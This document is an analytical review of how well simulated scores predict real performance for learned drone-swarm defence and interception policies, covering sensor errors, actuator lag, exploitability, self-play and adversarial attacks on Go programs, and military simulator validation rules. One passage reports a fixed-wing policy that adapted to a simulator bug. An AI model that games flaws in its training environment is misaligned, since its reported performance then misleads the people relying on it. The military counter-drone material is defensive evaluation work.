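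Developers can randomise the number of drones, the entry side and the site's layout, provided the network receives the zones' positions and can accept swarms of different sizes. This may reduce performance under the original conditions. One method that Muratore and colleagues tested, which concentrates training on the hardest conditions, did worse than the others under ordinary ones. A defence policy trained on varied sites and swarms might therefore beat the rule by less than 11.4 points on Palmas's original attacks, but still be the better choice for an owner who doesn't know how many drones will attack.

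## Sensor errors, delays and physical effects missing from the simulator

Varying the swarm and the site changes the attacks, but the policy still gets its information from simulated sensors, and simulated effectors still carry out its choices. If the simulated sensors or effectors perform better than real ones would, the error affects every episode.

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* includes more sensor error than the studies that give their policies every drone's exact position. Each position reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.75 metres for small drones, 0.5 for medium ones and 0.25 for large ones. The simulated sensors also report the wrong size for a drone in 20% of cases and the wrong payload in 20% to 60%, depending on the true payload.

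Nothing else appears in the list of sensor settings. The simulated sensors never miss a drone, so the policy always has a reading for all fifty, and they never produce false tracks (reports of drones that aren't there). Their readings have no lasting bias (an error that stays the same from one reading to the next) and reach the policy without delay. The typical error doesn't vary with distance, so it is the same for a small drone at the far edge of the box as for one directly overhead. Palmas cites no measurements for the error values.

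### Errors that average out and errors that remain

Independent random errors are the easiest kind to reduce, because they partly cancel in an average. If one reading has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Nine readings of a small drone therefore cut the error from 0.75 metres to 0.25. A bias b is the same in every reading and doesn't cancel, so the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average is

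√(b² + σ²/n)

| Readings averaged | Typical error, no bias | Typical error, bias of 0.75 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 m | 1.06 m |
| 9 | 0.25 m | 0.79 m |
| 100 | 0.08 m | 0.75 m |

The drone moves while the sensor collects its readings. At ten readings a second, nine readings span 0.8 seconds, in which even a slow drone flies 8 metres. Fitting a straight line through the readings corrects for this movement as long as the drone flies straight. The fitted position then has an error of 0.25 metres in the middle of the interval and 0.46 metres at the latest reading, compared with 0.75 metres for a single reading. But a sensor that points half a degree off misplaces everything 100 metres away by 0.87 metres, and taking more readings does not reduce that error.

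The same distinction applies to payloads. The simulated sensors recognise a high payload correctly 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of nine readings will be correct about 90% of the time. If the same error repeats in every reading, for example because a drone looks harmless from every angle, the majority will still be correct only 70% of the time.

With an uncorrected delay of 0.2 seconds, the measured position of a drone flying at 30 metres per second is wrong by 6 metres, eight times the largest standard deviation in Palmas's simulator. If the delay is known, the defence can project the drone's path forward, but the projection is accurate only while the drone flies straight. If the drone turns through a right angle just after the sensor observes it, the projected position is 8.5 metres from the real one, compared with 6 metres for the uncorrected reading.

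A position error of 6 metres would probably have little effect on the ranking of drones that are 50 metres apart. It would affect the shots much more, because the simulated chance of a hit depends on the distance between the effector's line of aim and the drone's actual position.

Real sensors also miss drones and report false ones. According to *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), which describes a European test method, drones and birds produce similar signals, so false alarms are hard to eliminate. Detection systems also work less well in bad weather and when several objects are in the air, as in a swarm attack. Experience from real incidents is limited, since only 5% of the reports in a review of more than 200 drone incidents in Europe indicated a working detection system.

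### A simulated camera with more realistic errors

In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko simulated lasting bias, missed detections and delay, none of which Palmas's settings include. Their learned policy uses a single camera to fly a small aeroplane towards another aircraft. It controls the flight directly and doesn't choose between targets, so its scores can't be compared with Palmas's, but the study is a good example of tougher sensor tests.

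A detection program draws a box around the target in each camera image. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, predicts the target's position and corrects the prediction whenever a new detection arrives. The correction is larger when the prediction is less certain compared with the detection. When no detection arrives, the filter continues with its prediction alone.

The simulated bias represents a box that is wrong in the same way for many images in a row, for example because it encloses the target's body but not its wings. The system estimates distance from the target's apparent width, so a box that is 12% too narrow makes the target seem about 14% further away. The bias drifts gradually, and an error largely fades after a second or two. Averaging one second of readings, or 50 images, reduces such an error by only about 14%, whereas it would reduce independent errors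 by about 86%.

Detection losses come in clusters. Suppose the camera detects the target in half of all images. If each loss were independent, only one gap in about 34 million would last longer than half a second. If the gaps lasted 0.7 seconds on average, as they do in one of the later training stages, about half would last longer than that. The overall detection rate is the same in both cases, so it is a very poor measure of how demanding a test is on its own. Van Hamersveld and colleagues found that the filter easily compensated for the mostly independent errors they started with. The clustered losses test how the policy behaves when its information is old.

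The simulated camera also delays each detection by up to 0.06 seconds. The program interprets the late detection using the aircraft's current orientation, so any rotation during the delay becomes an error in direction. If the aircraft rotates at 57 degrees per second, the error can reach 3.4 degrees, or nearly 5 metres at a distance of 80 metres. The error almost disappears in steady flight, so a test without sharp turns would miss it.

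These kinds of error are realistic, but their sizes are partly guesswork. Van Hamersveld and colleagues had no measurements of how well their detection program performed, so they trained the policy with as much noise as possible.

### The comparison with classical guidance

The study compared the learned policy with two classical methods. Pure pursuit keeps the aircraft pointed at the target, and proportional navigation turns the aircraft in proportion to how quickly the direction to the target is changing. All three controllers received the same filtered camera information, which makes the comparison fairer, but the researchers tuned them less evenly. They set sixteen values of the classical autopilot by hand and searched for the best setting of each guidance method, while they trained more than 120 learned policies and reported the one that succeeded in real flight.

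In the simulator, an interception meant coming within 3 metres of the target. The learned policy, pure pursuit and proportional navigation all succeeded almost every time under the easiest conditions and did worse as conditions became harder. With the realistic camera, the learned policy did best overall. It intercepted 78% of strongly manoeuvring targets, compared with 62% for pure pursuit and 54% for proportional navigation. But against targets flying straight at 20 metres per second, a speed partly outside the range used in training, it succeeded only 70.2% of the time, compared with 91.8% for pure pursuit. The direction of approach mattered even more. The learned policy's success rate fell from 83.3% in the kind of approach it had mostly trained on to 47.2% at the worst angle tested.

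The camera model also affected which classical method looked better. Proportional navigation did slightly better than pure pursuit in the hardest stages with an ideal camera that never lost a target in front of it, but worse with the realistic camera, because it does less to keep the target in view. A researcher who left out the sensor errors could therefore have picked the wrong method.

After the flight tests, van Hamersveld and colleagues found a programming error in the simulator that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. They corrected it before running the comparison but did not retrain the policy. The policy scored slightly lower in the corrected simulator, even though turning had become easier, so it had evidently adapted to the error. The loss was small, but it supports the concern that training can reward behaviour that works only in the simulator. The learned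 policy was also at a disadvantage in the comparison as a result.

### From virtual targets to a real one

In the early flights, the pilots struggled to keep a moving target in the camera's view while switching on the policy, and the detection program was less reliable than the researchers had expected. Failures were hard to explain because either the controller or the camera system could have been at fault.

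The researchers therefore replaced the real target with a virtual one. A program used the aircraft's position and orientation to calculate where the virtual target would appear in the image, then passed that position to the filter as if the camera had detected it. The aircraft, the wind and the onboard equipment were real, but the detections never failed, so any remaining failure was much more likely to come from the controller, the filter or the flight model.

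Testers of counter-drone sensors make a similar separation. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024) reports two field trials that measured detection, tracking and identification both separately and together. *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a test method from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), also covers clock synchronisation and an independent record of the drones' true positions. Without synchronised clocks, testers could mistake a 0.2-second timing difference for a 6-metre sensor error when a drone is flying at 30 metres per second.

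The tests with virtual targets revealed that the policy had received flight data only 10 to 20 times a second in earlier flights, although it had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. Once the rates matched, the aircraft passed through the stationary virtual target in five of six engagements. In two of those five, the pilot switched the policy off just before the aircraft reached the target, but onboard video showed that it still passed through without pilot input. In the sixth, the aircraft turned away about 70 metres from the target. The researchers could not confirm the cause because they had not recorded the filter's estimates.

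The policy originally also received the time since the start of the engagement as an input. In training, this time never exceeded the length of an episode. In flight, the controller ran continuously while a person switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so this time grew far beyond its training range and the policy behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input. A simulated test with the same timing as training would not have revealed either problem.

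The next tests used a virtual target moving at 8 metres per second, then a real aircraft whose pilot tried to evade. The table is based on the assumption that the engagements in each row were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Target | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, virtual | 5 of 6 | 36% to 99.6% |
| Moving, virtual | 4 of 8 | 16% to 84% |
| Moving, real | 3 of 6 | 12% to 88% |

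The result for the stationary target may be partly due to luck, because the researchers stopped developing new policies once one had passed this test. They tested the same policy against the moving targets, so those results do not have this problem. Against the moving virtual target, the aircraft missed twice, and the researchers broke off two more attempts because the aircraft was steering away. They suspect that the filter had produced estimates far outside the range used in the policy's training.

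Success meant something different in the tests with a real target. The pilots took over before the aircraft could collide, and the target's flight log failed 17 seconds after launch, so there is no exact record of how close they came. In the three successes, the distances estimated from video images were 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, and the filter's last estimates were 3, 4 and 6 metres. The true distances may have been smaller, but two of the successes, and possibly all three, might not have counted as interceptions under the simulator's 3-metre limit.

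In one failure, both the detection program and the operators mistook a bird or another aircraft for the target. The simulator did not include this kind of error. When the detections stopped, the policy kept chasing the filter's prediction. Training with long detection losses may have encouraged this behaviour, which helps when the target is real. In one successful engagement, the camera lost the target for 1.7 seconds and then found it again.

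Van Hamersveld and colleagues conclude that the policy performed comparably in flight and in simulation. The flights are good evidence that it can work outside the simulator, but six engagements with a real target are too few to show whether the gap between simulated and real performance is almost zero or very large. The successes also don't show that the simulator was accurate, because the policy flew well even though its training had made turning twice as hard as it should have been and the flight model fitted some of the measured forces poorly. Training with domain randomisation presumably helped it to tolerate such errors.

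### Wind, lag and turning time

*E2E-Fly* (2026), a study of drones trained in simulation, lists sensor noise, delay and differences in flight dynamics as main sources of the sim-to-real gap and notes that all three are hard to calibrate. A policy may also exploit a simplified flight model. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that jerky movements can be optimal in an idealised simulator but strain the rotors and weaken control on a real drone.

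Wind can act as random noise or as a steady bias. The outdoor flight study added a random error of about 5% to the drone's movement at every step, partly to represent wind. Such errors tend to cancel out over many steps, whereas a steady wind keeps pushing the drone in the same direction. A policy that handles the random errors well may still drift in a steady wind, so a test needs to include both random errors and steady wind.

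Actuators, such as motors and control surfaces, also take time to respond. A common model describes this lag with a time constant, the time an actuator needs to complete 63% of a change. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) notes that simulators often assume an immediate response, although measurements on very small drones gave a motor time constant of about 0.15 seconds. When researchers flew policies trained without this lag, the drones went into "catastrophic oscillations". The lag can cause this because the policy keeps correcting an error that earlier commands are already fixing, so the drone overshoots.

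The lag varies between machines. The fixed-wing simulator uses 0.05 seconds for the control surfaces and 0.4 seconds for the propeller. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.005 seconds for the motors of drones that weigh about 40 grams. A value that is realistic for one machine can therefore be wrong by a factor of thirty or more for another.

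Palmas's effectors have a maximum turning speed but no listed limit on acceleration. In the simulator, a horizontal turn of 45 degrees takes half a second, which is also the weapon's recharge time. If a real effector needed half a second to reach full speed and another half-second to stop, the same turn would take a full second, and the effector would lose half a second of firing time.

Some simplifications make the defence's task harder. The simulated drones follow straight segments with sharp corners, whereas a real drone has to slow down or fly a curve. The curve may be easier to track. Adding a missing effect to the simulator therefore might not lower the policy's score, and the combined effect can't be worked out from a list of omissions.

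### Uncertain hits and mistaken damage reports

Hit probability is one of the most important numbers in a simulator like Palmas's because it determines how much damage a well-aimed shot prevents. Palmas uses a single curve of hit probability against miss distance for all effectors. The curve falls in straight segments as the miss distance grows, and its shape is based on the typical construction of multirotor drones. The paper reports no firing tests that support the curve.

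Suppose real hit probabilities are 20% lower than simulated ones at every miss distance. If the damage prevented falls in the same proportion, the policy would prevent roughly 20% less damage than it does in simulation.

| Average damage | Hand-written rule | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 52.1% | 40.7% | 11.4 points |
| Hit probabilities 20% lower | 61.7% | 52.6% | 9.2 points |

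The learned policy keeps most of its lead but allows slightly more damage than the rule did in the published test. Changing the shape of the curve could also affect the comparison, because it would change which shots are worth taking.

Palmas's policy also receives an exact report of which drones are out of action. A real defence has to judge this from sensor readings, and it may write off a drone that is still flying. If each shot stops its drone with probability p, and the defence writes off a drone after a miss with probability f, the probability of eventually stopping it is

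p/(p + (1 − p)f)

This assumes the defence has time for as many shots as it needs. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the result is 91%, so about one drone in eleven gets through only because the defence stopped shooting at it. The action mask could make this mistake permanent, because it prevents the policy from choosing any drone the defence believes is out of action. The opposite mistake wastes shots on drones that are already falling.

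### Does choosing targets avoid the physics?

Palmas argues that a policy which only chooses targets is separate from the low-level control of drones and effectors. According to the paper, this separation simplifies training and deployment and lets the policy "generalize across hardware and platform types". Existing defence systems often also use one part to choose targets and another to aim at them.

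The argument has some merit. Palmas's policy does not command motors, so it can't cause the kind of oscillation that crashes a small drone. A separate controller can correct small aiming errors. The same target list could also, in principle, go to different kinds of effector.

The policy was trained on the damage that followed its choice of targets, and that damage depended on simulated turning, recharging and hits, so changing the physics can change which target is the right choice. For example, an effector might face two approaching drones, both carrying low payloads and both 1.2 seconds from impact. One is 30 degrees to the left and heading for a zone of value 5, and the other is 90 degrees to the right and heading for a zone of value 10. Each shot has a 50% chance of stopping its drone, and the effector needs half a second between shots.

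| Turning speed | Expected value saved by turning left | Expected value saved by turning right |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees per second | 3.75 | 5 |
| 60 degrees per second | 3.75 | 0 |

The effector can fire twice if it turns left, at either speed. If it turns right, it can fire once at the higher speed, but at the lower speed it arrives too late. It does not have time to deal with both drones. A policy trained at 90 degrees per second would learn to turn right, which would save nothing on a slower effector.

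The policy's inputs offer limited help because they include each effector's direction and whether it is still turning, but not how fast it turns. The paper describes adding earlier positions for the drones but not for the effectors, so the network apparently can't work out the speed by comparing successive directions. It can detect that an effector hasn't finished turning towards a target, but only after choosing that target.

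Researchers could measure how far the abstraction holds by changing the turning speed in the simulator and testing two policies there: the original one and one retrained at the new speed. The total increase in damage would then split into two parts:

original policy's increase in damage = (retrained policy's damage at new speed − original policy's damage at old speed) + (original policy's damage at new speed − retrained policy's damage at new speed)

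The part in the first brackets is the extra damage caused by having a slower effector, even with a policy trained for it. The rest is the extra damage caused by training with the wrong speed. If damage under the original policy rose from 41% to 50% with the slower effector, and a policy retrained for that effector let through 47%, six of the nine percentage points would come from the slower effector and three from the mismatch in training. These figures are invented, and a real comparison should train each policy several times because results vary between runs. If the extra damage from the mismatch stayed close to zero across a realistic range of turning speeds, recharge times and hit probabilities, Palmas's argument would have good support, but the published test used only one set of values.

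### A real pursuer and a simulated evader

*Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* reports a physical test that covered only part of the gap between simulation and a real engagement. The real pursuer flew for 28 seconds without crashing or leaving the indoor arena and made seven catches. The evader existed only in a computer, so the researchers identified the catches afterwards from the flight logs. The pursuer's policy ran on a ground computer, which sent commands by radio 100 times a second.

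The flight tested the pursuer's physical model and the simulated delay in sending commands. It did not test the sensors, the evader's behaviour or flight model, the contact between net and drone, or the effect of one drone's airflow on the other.

Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz also measured the model's errors directly. Every hundredth of a second, they compared the drone's recorded state with the state the simulator had predicted from the previous step. The typical error was 9 millimetres in horizontal position and 0.07 metres per second in horizontal velocity. These are single-step errors, which can accumulate. Over one second, the velocity errors would add up to about 0.7 metres per second if they were independent, or 7 metres per second if they all pointed the same way. A policy can correct much of this in flight because it keeps receiving new measurements, but the one-step figures alone don't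 show how well the simulator predicts a whole chase.

The seven catches came from a single continuous flight, and the paper does not state how many flights the team attempted. In simulation, the pursuer crashed alone in 14.2% of episodes against the learned evader in an arena of this size. At that rate, it would complete seven episodes without crashing about a third of the time, so a flight without a crash is weak evidence that the real crash rate is lower. The researchers write that their policies remain sensitive to errors in quantities such as mass and motor limits, and that measuring the catch rate properly would take many more flights.

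Sánchez Roncero and colleagues went further by flying both the pursuer and the evader as real drones, in 42 indoor flights. Their main learned pursuer caught the evader trained with the same method in all five attempts. Motion capture again replaced onboard sensors, and every flight started with a full battery, which removed another source of variation.

The capture distance also changed between simulation and flight. In the simulator, a capture meant that the drones' centres came within 0.1 metres of each other. Real propeller guards could touch before that happened, so the researchers used 0.15 metres in flight, which more than tripled the capture volume around the evader. The main pursuer was relatively weak against a hovering evader in simulation, but caught it in all five flight attempts. The larger capture distance may explain some of that difference, so the flights do not show that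 the policy performs better on real drones than in the simulator.

| Test | Real parts | Simulated or idealised parts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing aircraft, virtual target | Aircraft, wind, onboard equipment | Target and its detection |
| Fixed-wing aircraft, real target | Aircraft, wind, camera, target | Final contact |
| Indoor pursuer, simulated evader | Pursuer, radio link | Evader, sensors, contact with the net |
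| Two indoor drones | Both drones, radio link | Sensors, capture device |

All four tests involved one pursuer and one target. None tested a policy that must choose among fifty drones, where a missed detection or false track could affect both which drone an effector turns towards and how accurately it aims.

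## Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker can seek out a policy's weak points, unlike wind, sensor errors and turning delays. If the simulator rarely generates a type of attack, a policy can fail against it with little effect on its average damage. An opponent who knows about that failure can choose the same attack every time.

The attackers in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* represent low-cost adversaries, and Palmas describes their behaviour as "pre-computed and non-adaptive". A heavy loss for the defence in one episode does not make similar attacks more likely in the next. The 500 test episodes therefore measure how well the policy performs against attackers who do not adapt to it.

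### Average, worst case and exploitability

Let D(π, a) be the average damage when the defence uses policy π and the attacker uses plan a. A plan can be a set of fixed paths or a rule for reacting during the attack. If a test contains plans a₁ to a_K in shares q₁ to q_K, the policy's average damage is

A(π) = q₁·D(π, a₁) + … + q_K·D(π, a_K)

The researcher sets these shares. If the attacker chooses the plan instead, the policy's worst case is

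W(π) = max D(π, a), taken over all plans a

The plan that does the most damage is the attacker's best response. Some of this damage may be unavoidable, because even a perfect defence has a worst case. The game value v is the lowest worst case that any policy can achieve, including policies that switch at random between others. Exploitability is the damage above that level:

E(π) = W(π) − v

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the same quantity for each player in a game and average it over both players.

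In this invented example, a site owner chooses between two policies and an attacker chooses between two plans. The test uses plan 1 in 90% of episodes.

| | Damage under plan 1 | Damage under plan 2 | Test average | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist policy | 20 | 80 | 26 | 80 | 30 |
| Generalist policy | 45 | 50 | 45.5 | 50 | 0 |

Plan 2 does at least 50 points of damage whichever of the two policies the owner uses, and switching between them at random does not help, so the game value is 50. The specialist does much better on average, but its worst case is much worse. It would win any test where plan 2 made up less than about 45% of attacks.

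### Training an opponent to find the worst case

Calculating a best response exactly requires working through every possible course of the game. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and it is infeasible for the board game Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. They therefore freeze the policy and use reinforcement learning to train an opponent against it. The opponent may not find the best response, so the damage it causes is only a lower bound on the worst case.

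Training an opponent to find a policy's weaknesses has been tested on games with known answers. In Leduc poker, a very small variant, opponents that used neural networks achieved 86% and 93% of the exact value against two different policies. In a larger poker game, a trained opponent achieved only 69% against a policy that always calls, while a search based on hand-written poker knowledge achieved 99%. Against a policy that plays at random, the trained opponent achieved 99% and the search 65%. One unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that a policy has no weakness, and it is safer to try several methods and report the result that is worst for the policy.

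Ordinary training does not necessarily reduce exploitability. One learned policy for Leduc poker was slightly more exploitable than random play.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it can exploit the policy.

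### Self-play and growing pools of opponents

Gavin and Bronz trained their net-carrying drones by self-play, with both sides learning at once. The attack improves as the defence does, so the defence policy is trained against attacks that nobody designed by hand. But the two sides can cycle through the same strategies, as players of rock-paper-scissors would if each kept switching to whatever beat the other's last choice. Training against a growing pool of earlier versions of the opponent makes this less likely.

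Policy-space response oracles are a more systematic version of the same idea. The program plays every policy in one side's pool against every policy in the other's and records the average results in a table. It uses the table to calculate the mix of policies that gives each side the best guaranteed result against the other's pool. It then trains a new policy for each side against the other side's mix, adds both to the pools and starts again.

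However large the pool becomes, a policy's worst result against it can only underestimate the true worst case:

max D(π, a) over the pool ≤ max D(π, a) over all plans

If the pool in the invented example contained only plan 1, the specialist's worst result in testing would be 20 points of damage, although plan 2 would do 80. The worst result against the pool would be an upper limit on the damage if the program could prove that no plan outside the pool did more. In practice, the program trains a new opponent for a limited time, and if it finds no stronger attack, the training may simply have been too short.

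### A test of self-play with simulated swarms

*UC-PSRO*, published in August 2026, applied response oracles to a simulated swarm. Its main learned policy controls the attacking side, the reverse of Palmas's study. Twenty-five drones try to reach an objective protected by three fixed defences and three mobile interceptors. Each of the eight training rounds produced a new policy for the swarm and another for the interceptors, with 80 updates per policy.

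The study compared the exploitability of two swarm policies, one trained through self-play and the other only against a scripted defence. It froze both policies and trained a new opponent from scratch against each.

| Swarm policy | Opponent's average reward (20 episodes) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against a scripted defence | −0.39 | 1.08 |
| Trained by self-play | +0.24 | 0.31 |

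A lower reward for the opponent means a less exploitable swarm, so self-play brought no measured benefit. The study describes the two policies as statistically indistinguishable at this training budget, but self-play may have produced the worse policy. If the 20 episodes were independent, the policy trained without self-play was ahead by about 2.5 standard errors. However, the study appears to have trained only one opponent against each policy, and other training seeds could easily reverse the order.

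The opponent's reward also differs from exploitability because the game value, which is unknown, has not been subtracted from it. A reward near zero therefore does not mean that a policy is nearly unexploitable. The unknown value cancels when one policy's figure is subtracted from the other's.

The result is weak evidence against self-play in general. The self-play policy also had to learn to follow changing mission priorities and cope with lost communications, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of self-play. In the study's main test, the self-play policy completed the mission in at most 1% of episodes, compared with 23% to 35% for the policy trained against the scripted defence. A third policy, with changing priorities but no self-play, did almost as badly. According to the study, 80 updates may also have been too few for the opponents to learn to exploit either policy.

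In an earlier version of the experiment, self-play had a tenfold advantage, but both policies had learned to stay away from the objective. The advantage disappeared after a change to the reward made them attempt the mission. Exploitability figures are therefore hard to interpret without evidence that the policies are performing their task.

### Strong Go programs with exploitable weaknesses

The clearest evidence that excellent average play can hide a serious weakness comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and with 4,096 search steps per move it plays far better than any human. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

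The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by leading it into positions that the program misjudged. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the decisive loss. A policy's confidence may therefore give no warning of failure. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness.

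In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to make the Go program KataGo robust to opponents trained to beat it. In one experiment, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training a new opponent against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the opponents from earlier rounds. But a new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final version, won 81% of games against it at 512 search steps per move.

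More search largely stopped that opponent, which won 4% of games at 4,096 search steps. But another opponent, trained for longer, won 42% at 65,536 steps. Two other defences, extra training on positions from known attacks and a different type of neural network, also failed against newly trained opponents. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack, and that their defences made new attacks harder to find but did not prevent them.

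### How often an attacker can practise

A physical attacker would usually have far fewer chances to practise than Wang and colleagues had against KataGo. They could run its network on any position as often as they liked, and it did not change in response. Each attempt against a real site uses up drones, and the defender can study the attack and change the policy before the next one.

Limiting an attacker's practice hides a policy's small weaknesses much better than its large ones, because small differences in damage are hard to detect in a few noisy attempts. Suppose damage has a standard deviation of 15 points from one attack to the next, and two attack plans differ by 10 points in average damage. An attacker would need about 35 attempts with each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the difference were 40 points, a handful of attempts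 with each plan would be enough.

An attacker with a copy of the policy could practise in a simulator instead, but that simulator would have a sim-to-real gap too. The Go results give mixed evidence on whether an attack carries over to a slightly different target. Wang and colleagues' trained opponent won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong programs it had not trained against. But a human expert who studied its games learned the general strategy and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server.

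Other differences make a physical site harder to defend than a Go position. Go players see the whole board and have a limited number of legal moves, while a real defence has imperfect sensors and may meet equipment its designers had not considered. But damage to a site is a matter of degree, so exploiting a weakness might raise the damage by ten points instead of turning a win into a loss. The Go results show that such weaknesses can exist in very strong policies, but they can't be used to estimate how much a drone defence would lose.

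Similar weaknesses have appeared in a simulation of computer-network defence, which is closer in purpose to site defence. Meijer (2024), in *The Art of Digital Deception*, tested a learned defender in 1,000 episodes against each of several attackers. The defender kept a critical server working in 99.7% to 100% of episodes against scripted attackers, but in only 59.4% against an attacker trained to beat it. That attacker could also practise freely against a fixed policy.

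### Drone races with different opponents

An opponent can expose a weakness in a policy without looking for one. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained policies to fly small drones in two-drone races. Their main policy learned by competing and was rewarded mostly for passing gates, with extra rewards for passing them ahead of its opponent. They compared it with three alternatives, running 50 simulated races for each pairing on each track.

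| Opponent's training | Track | Races won by the main policy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, rewarded for progress along the course | Figure-of-eight | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Alone, rewarded for progress along the course | Complex | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Alone, rewarded for gates and laps | Figure-of-eight | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| In competition, rewarded for progress and overtaking | Figure-of-eight | 33 of 50 (66%) |

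On the figure-of-eight track, the main policy won every race against the opponent rewarded for progress, but only 62% of races against the one rewarded for passing gates and completing laps. The second opponent was the slower of the two when flying alone, at 5.29 seconds per lap compared with 4.76. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that opponents sometimes collided with the main policy's drone or flew erratically, in ways it had not met in training. An average win rate therefore depends on which opponents the researchers include.

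They also flew three real races for each pairing on the figure-of-eight track. The opponent trained for progress and overtaking transferred badly to real flight and won no races, but all three of its races against the main policy ended in draws. The main policy crashed twice when it was clearly ahead and once near the start. If the main policy's chance of winning each race had still been 66%, as in simulation, it would have had only about a 4% chance of winning none of the three. The drop in its win rate is probably real, but three races are too few to estimate its size.

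The main policy otherwise transferred fairly well. Its average speeds in real and simulated flight differed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the policy trained alone for progress. Training against a competitor may narrow the physical part of the sim-to-real gap even if it leaves a policy vulnerable to unfamiliar opponents. Researchers should be careful about leaving weak opponents out of a test, since a poor racer caused the crashes and a poor Go player beat KataGo.

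### Attackers who do not adapt, and rules that also fail

Palmas's choice of attackers is reasonable if cheap drones can do little more than follow a preprogrammed path. The worst case over every possible reacting opponent is then too pessimistic. But the people who send the drones can still change the program between attacks, so the relevant worst case covers every plan that such drones could carry out. That set is smaller than the set of all possible plans but larger than the one in Palmas's test.

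An owner who is unsure whether attackers will adapt can weight each possibility by its probability. In the invented example, let λ be the probability that the attacker knows which plan does the most damage and uses it. The specialist's expected damage is then 26 + 54λ, and the generalist's is 45.5 + 4.5λ. For an owner concerned with average losses, the specialist is the better choice if λ is below about 39%. A large enough advantage on ordinary attacks can therefore justify a policy with a known weakness.

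A hand-written rule is also a fixed policy, and a short formula may be easier to predict than a neural network. Exploitability is therefore not a good reason to prefer the rule unless the rule's own exploitability has been measured. The hand-written swarm controller in *UC-PSRO*, for example, completed the mission in every episode of the main test, but the study did not train an opponent against it, so its exploitability is unknown.

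Rules are easier to repair than a learned policy because an engineer can see which condition to change, but fixing one fault may leave others. Wang and colleagues' first trained opponent exploited KataGo's habit of passing too early. After they added a hand-written restriction on passing, that opponent lost all 1,000 games. They then repeated the training against the restricted program and found the second weakness, which let an opponent beat KataGo even when KataGo used a great deal of search.

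To compare the two defences fairly in Palmas's simulator, researchers would train attackers separately against the learned policy and the rule, with the same computing budget and the same limits on what the drones can do. They would repeat the training with several seeds and test the strongest attackers on new episodes. Suppose the worst damage they found was 60% for the learned policy and 58% for the rule. The learned policy would still have the better average, but its 11.4-point advantage would disappear against an attacker who had time to adapt. Palmas's public code includes trained versions of the policy, so other researchers could run this comparison without physical tests.

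## How to test whether simulated scores predict real performance

Training attackers against both defences would show which defence has the worse weakness, but only in the simulator. To find out whether the simulator is right, researchers have to run some of the same attacks in the physical world and compare the results with its predictions.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Making a simulator trustworthy takes three steps. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended. Validation checks that the model matches the world well enough for a stated use. Accreditation is a responsible authority's decision to accept the simulator for that use.

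A program can pass verification and still fail validation. The error that made turning twice as hard in the fixed-wing simulator was a verification problem, because the designers had not intended it. The program in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* may calculate hit probabilities exactly as Palmas intended, but the paper reports no firing tests to validate them.

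Whether a simulator is accurate enough depends on its stated use. One whose effectors hit slightly too often may be good enough for choosing between two policies but not for predicting losses.

The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets formal rules for simulations that support military tests. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and replaced memoranda from 2002 and 2016. It covers operational tests, which check whether a system works under realistic conditions of use, and live-fire tests, which use real munitions. A separate department instruction makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) responsible for the procedures. A companion manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems has the same date, according to a list of policy documents titled *documents under review*.

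Under undated DOT&E guidance, which may be older than the manual, accrediting a simulator requires verification and validation suited to its specific intended use. The agency that runs the operational test makes its own assessment of the simulator, and DOT&E must agree to the accreditation plan before anyone carries it out. Testers should validate the full system as well as its components, though DOT&E considers realistic interaction among the components and the environment more important than validating every component individually. Testers must also understand the simulator's limitations before they use its results.

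Programmes plan these tests early. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a programme's test strategy covers where it will use simulation, how it will verify, validate and accredit the models, and what resources this will take.

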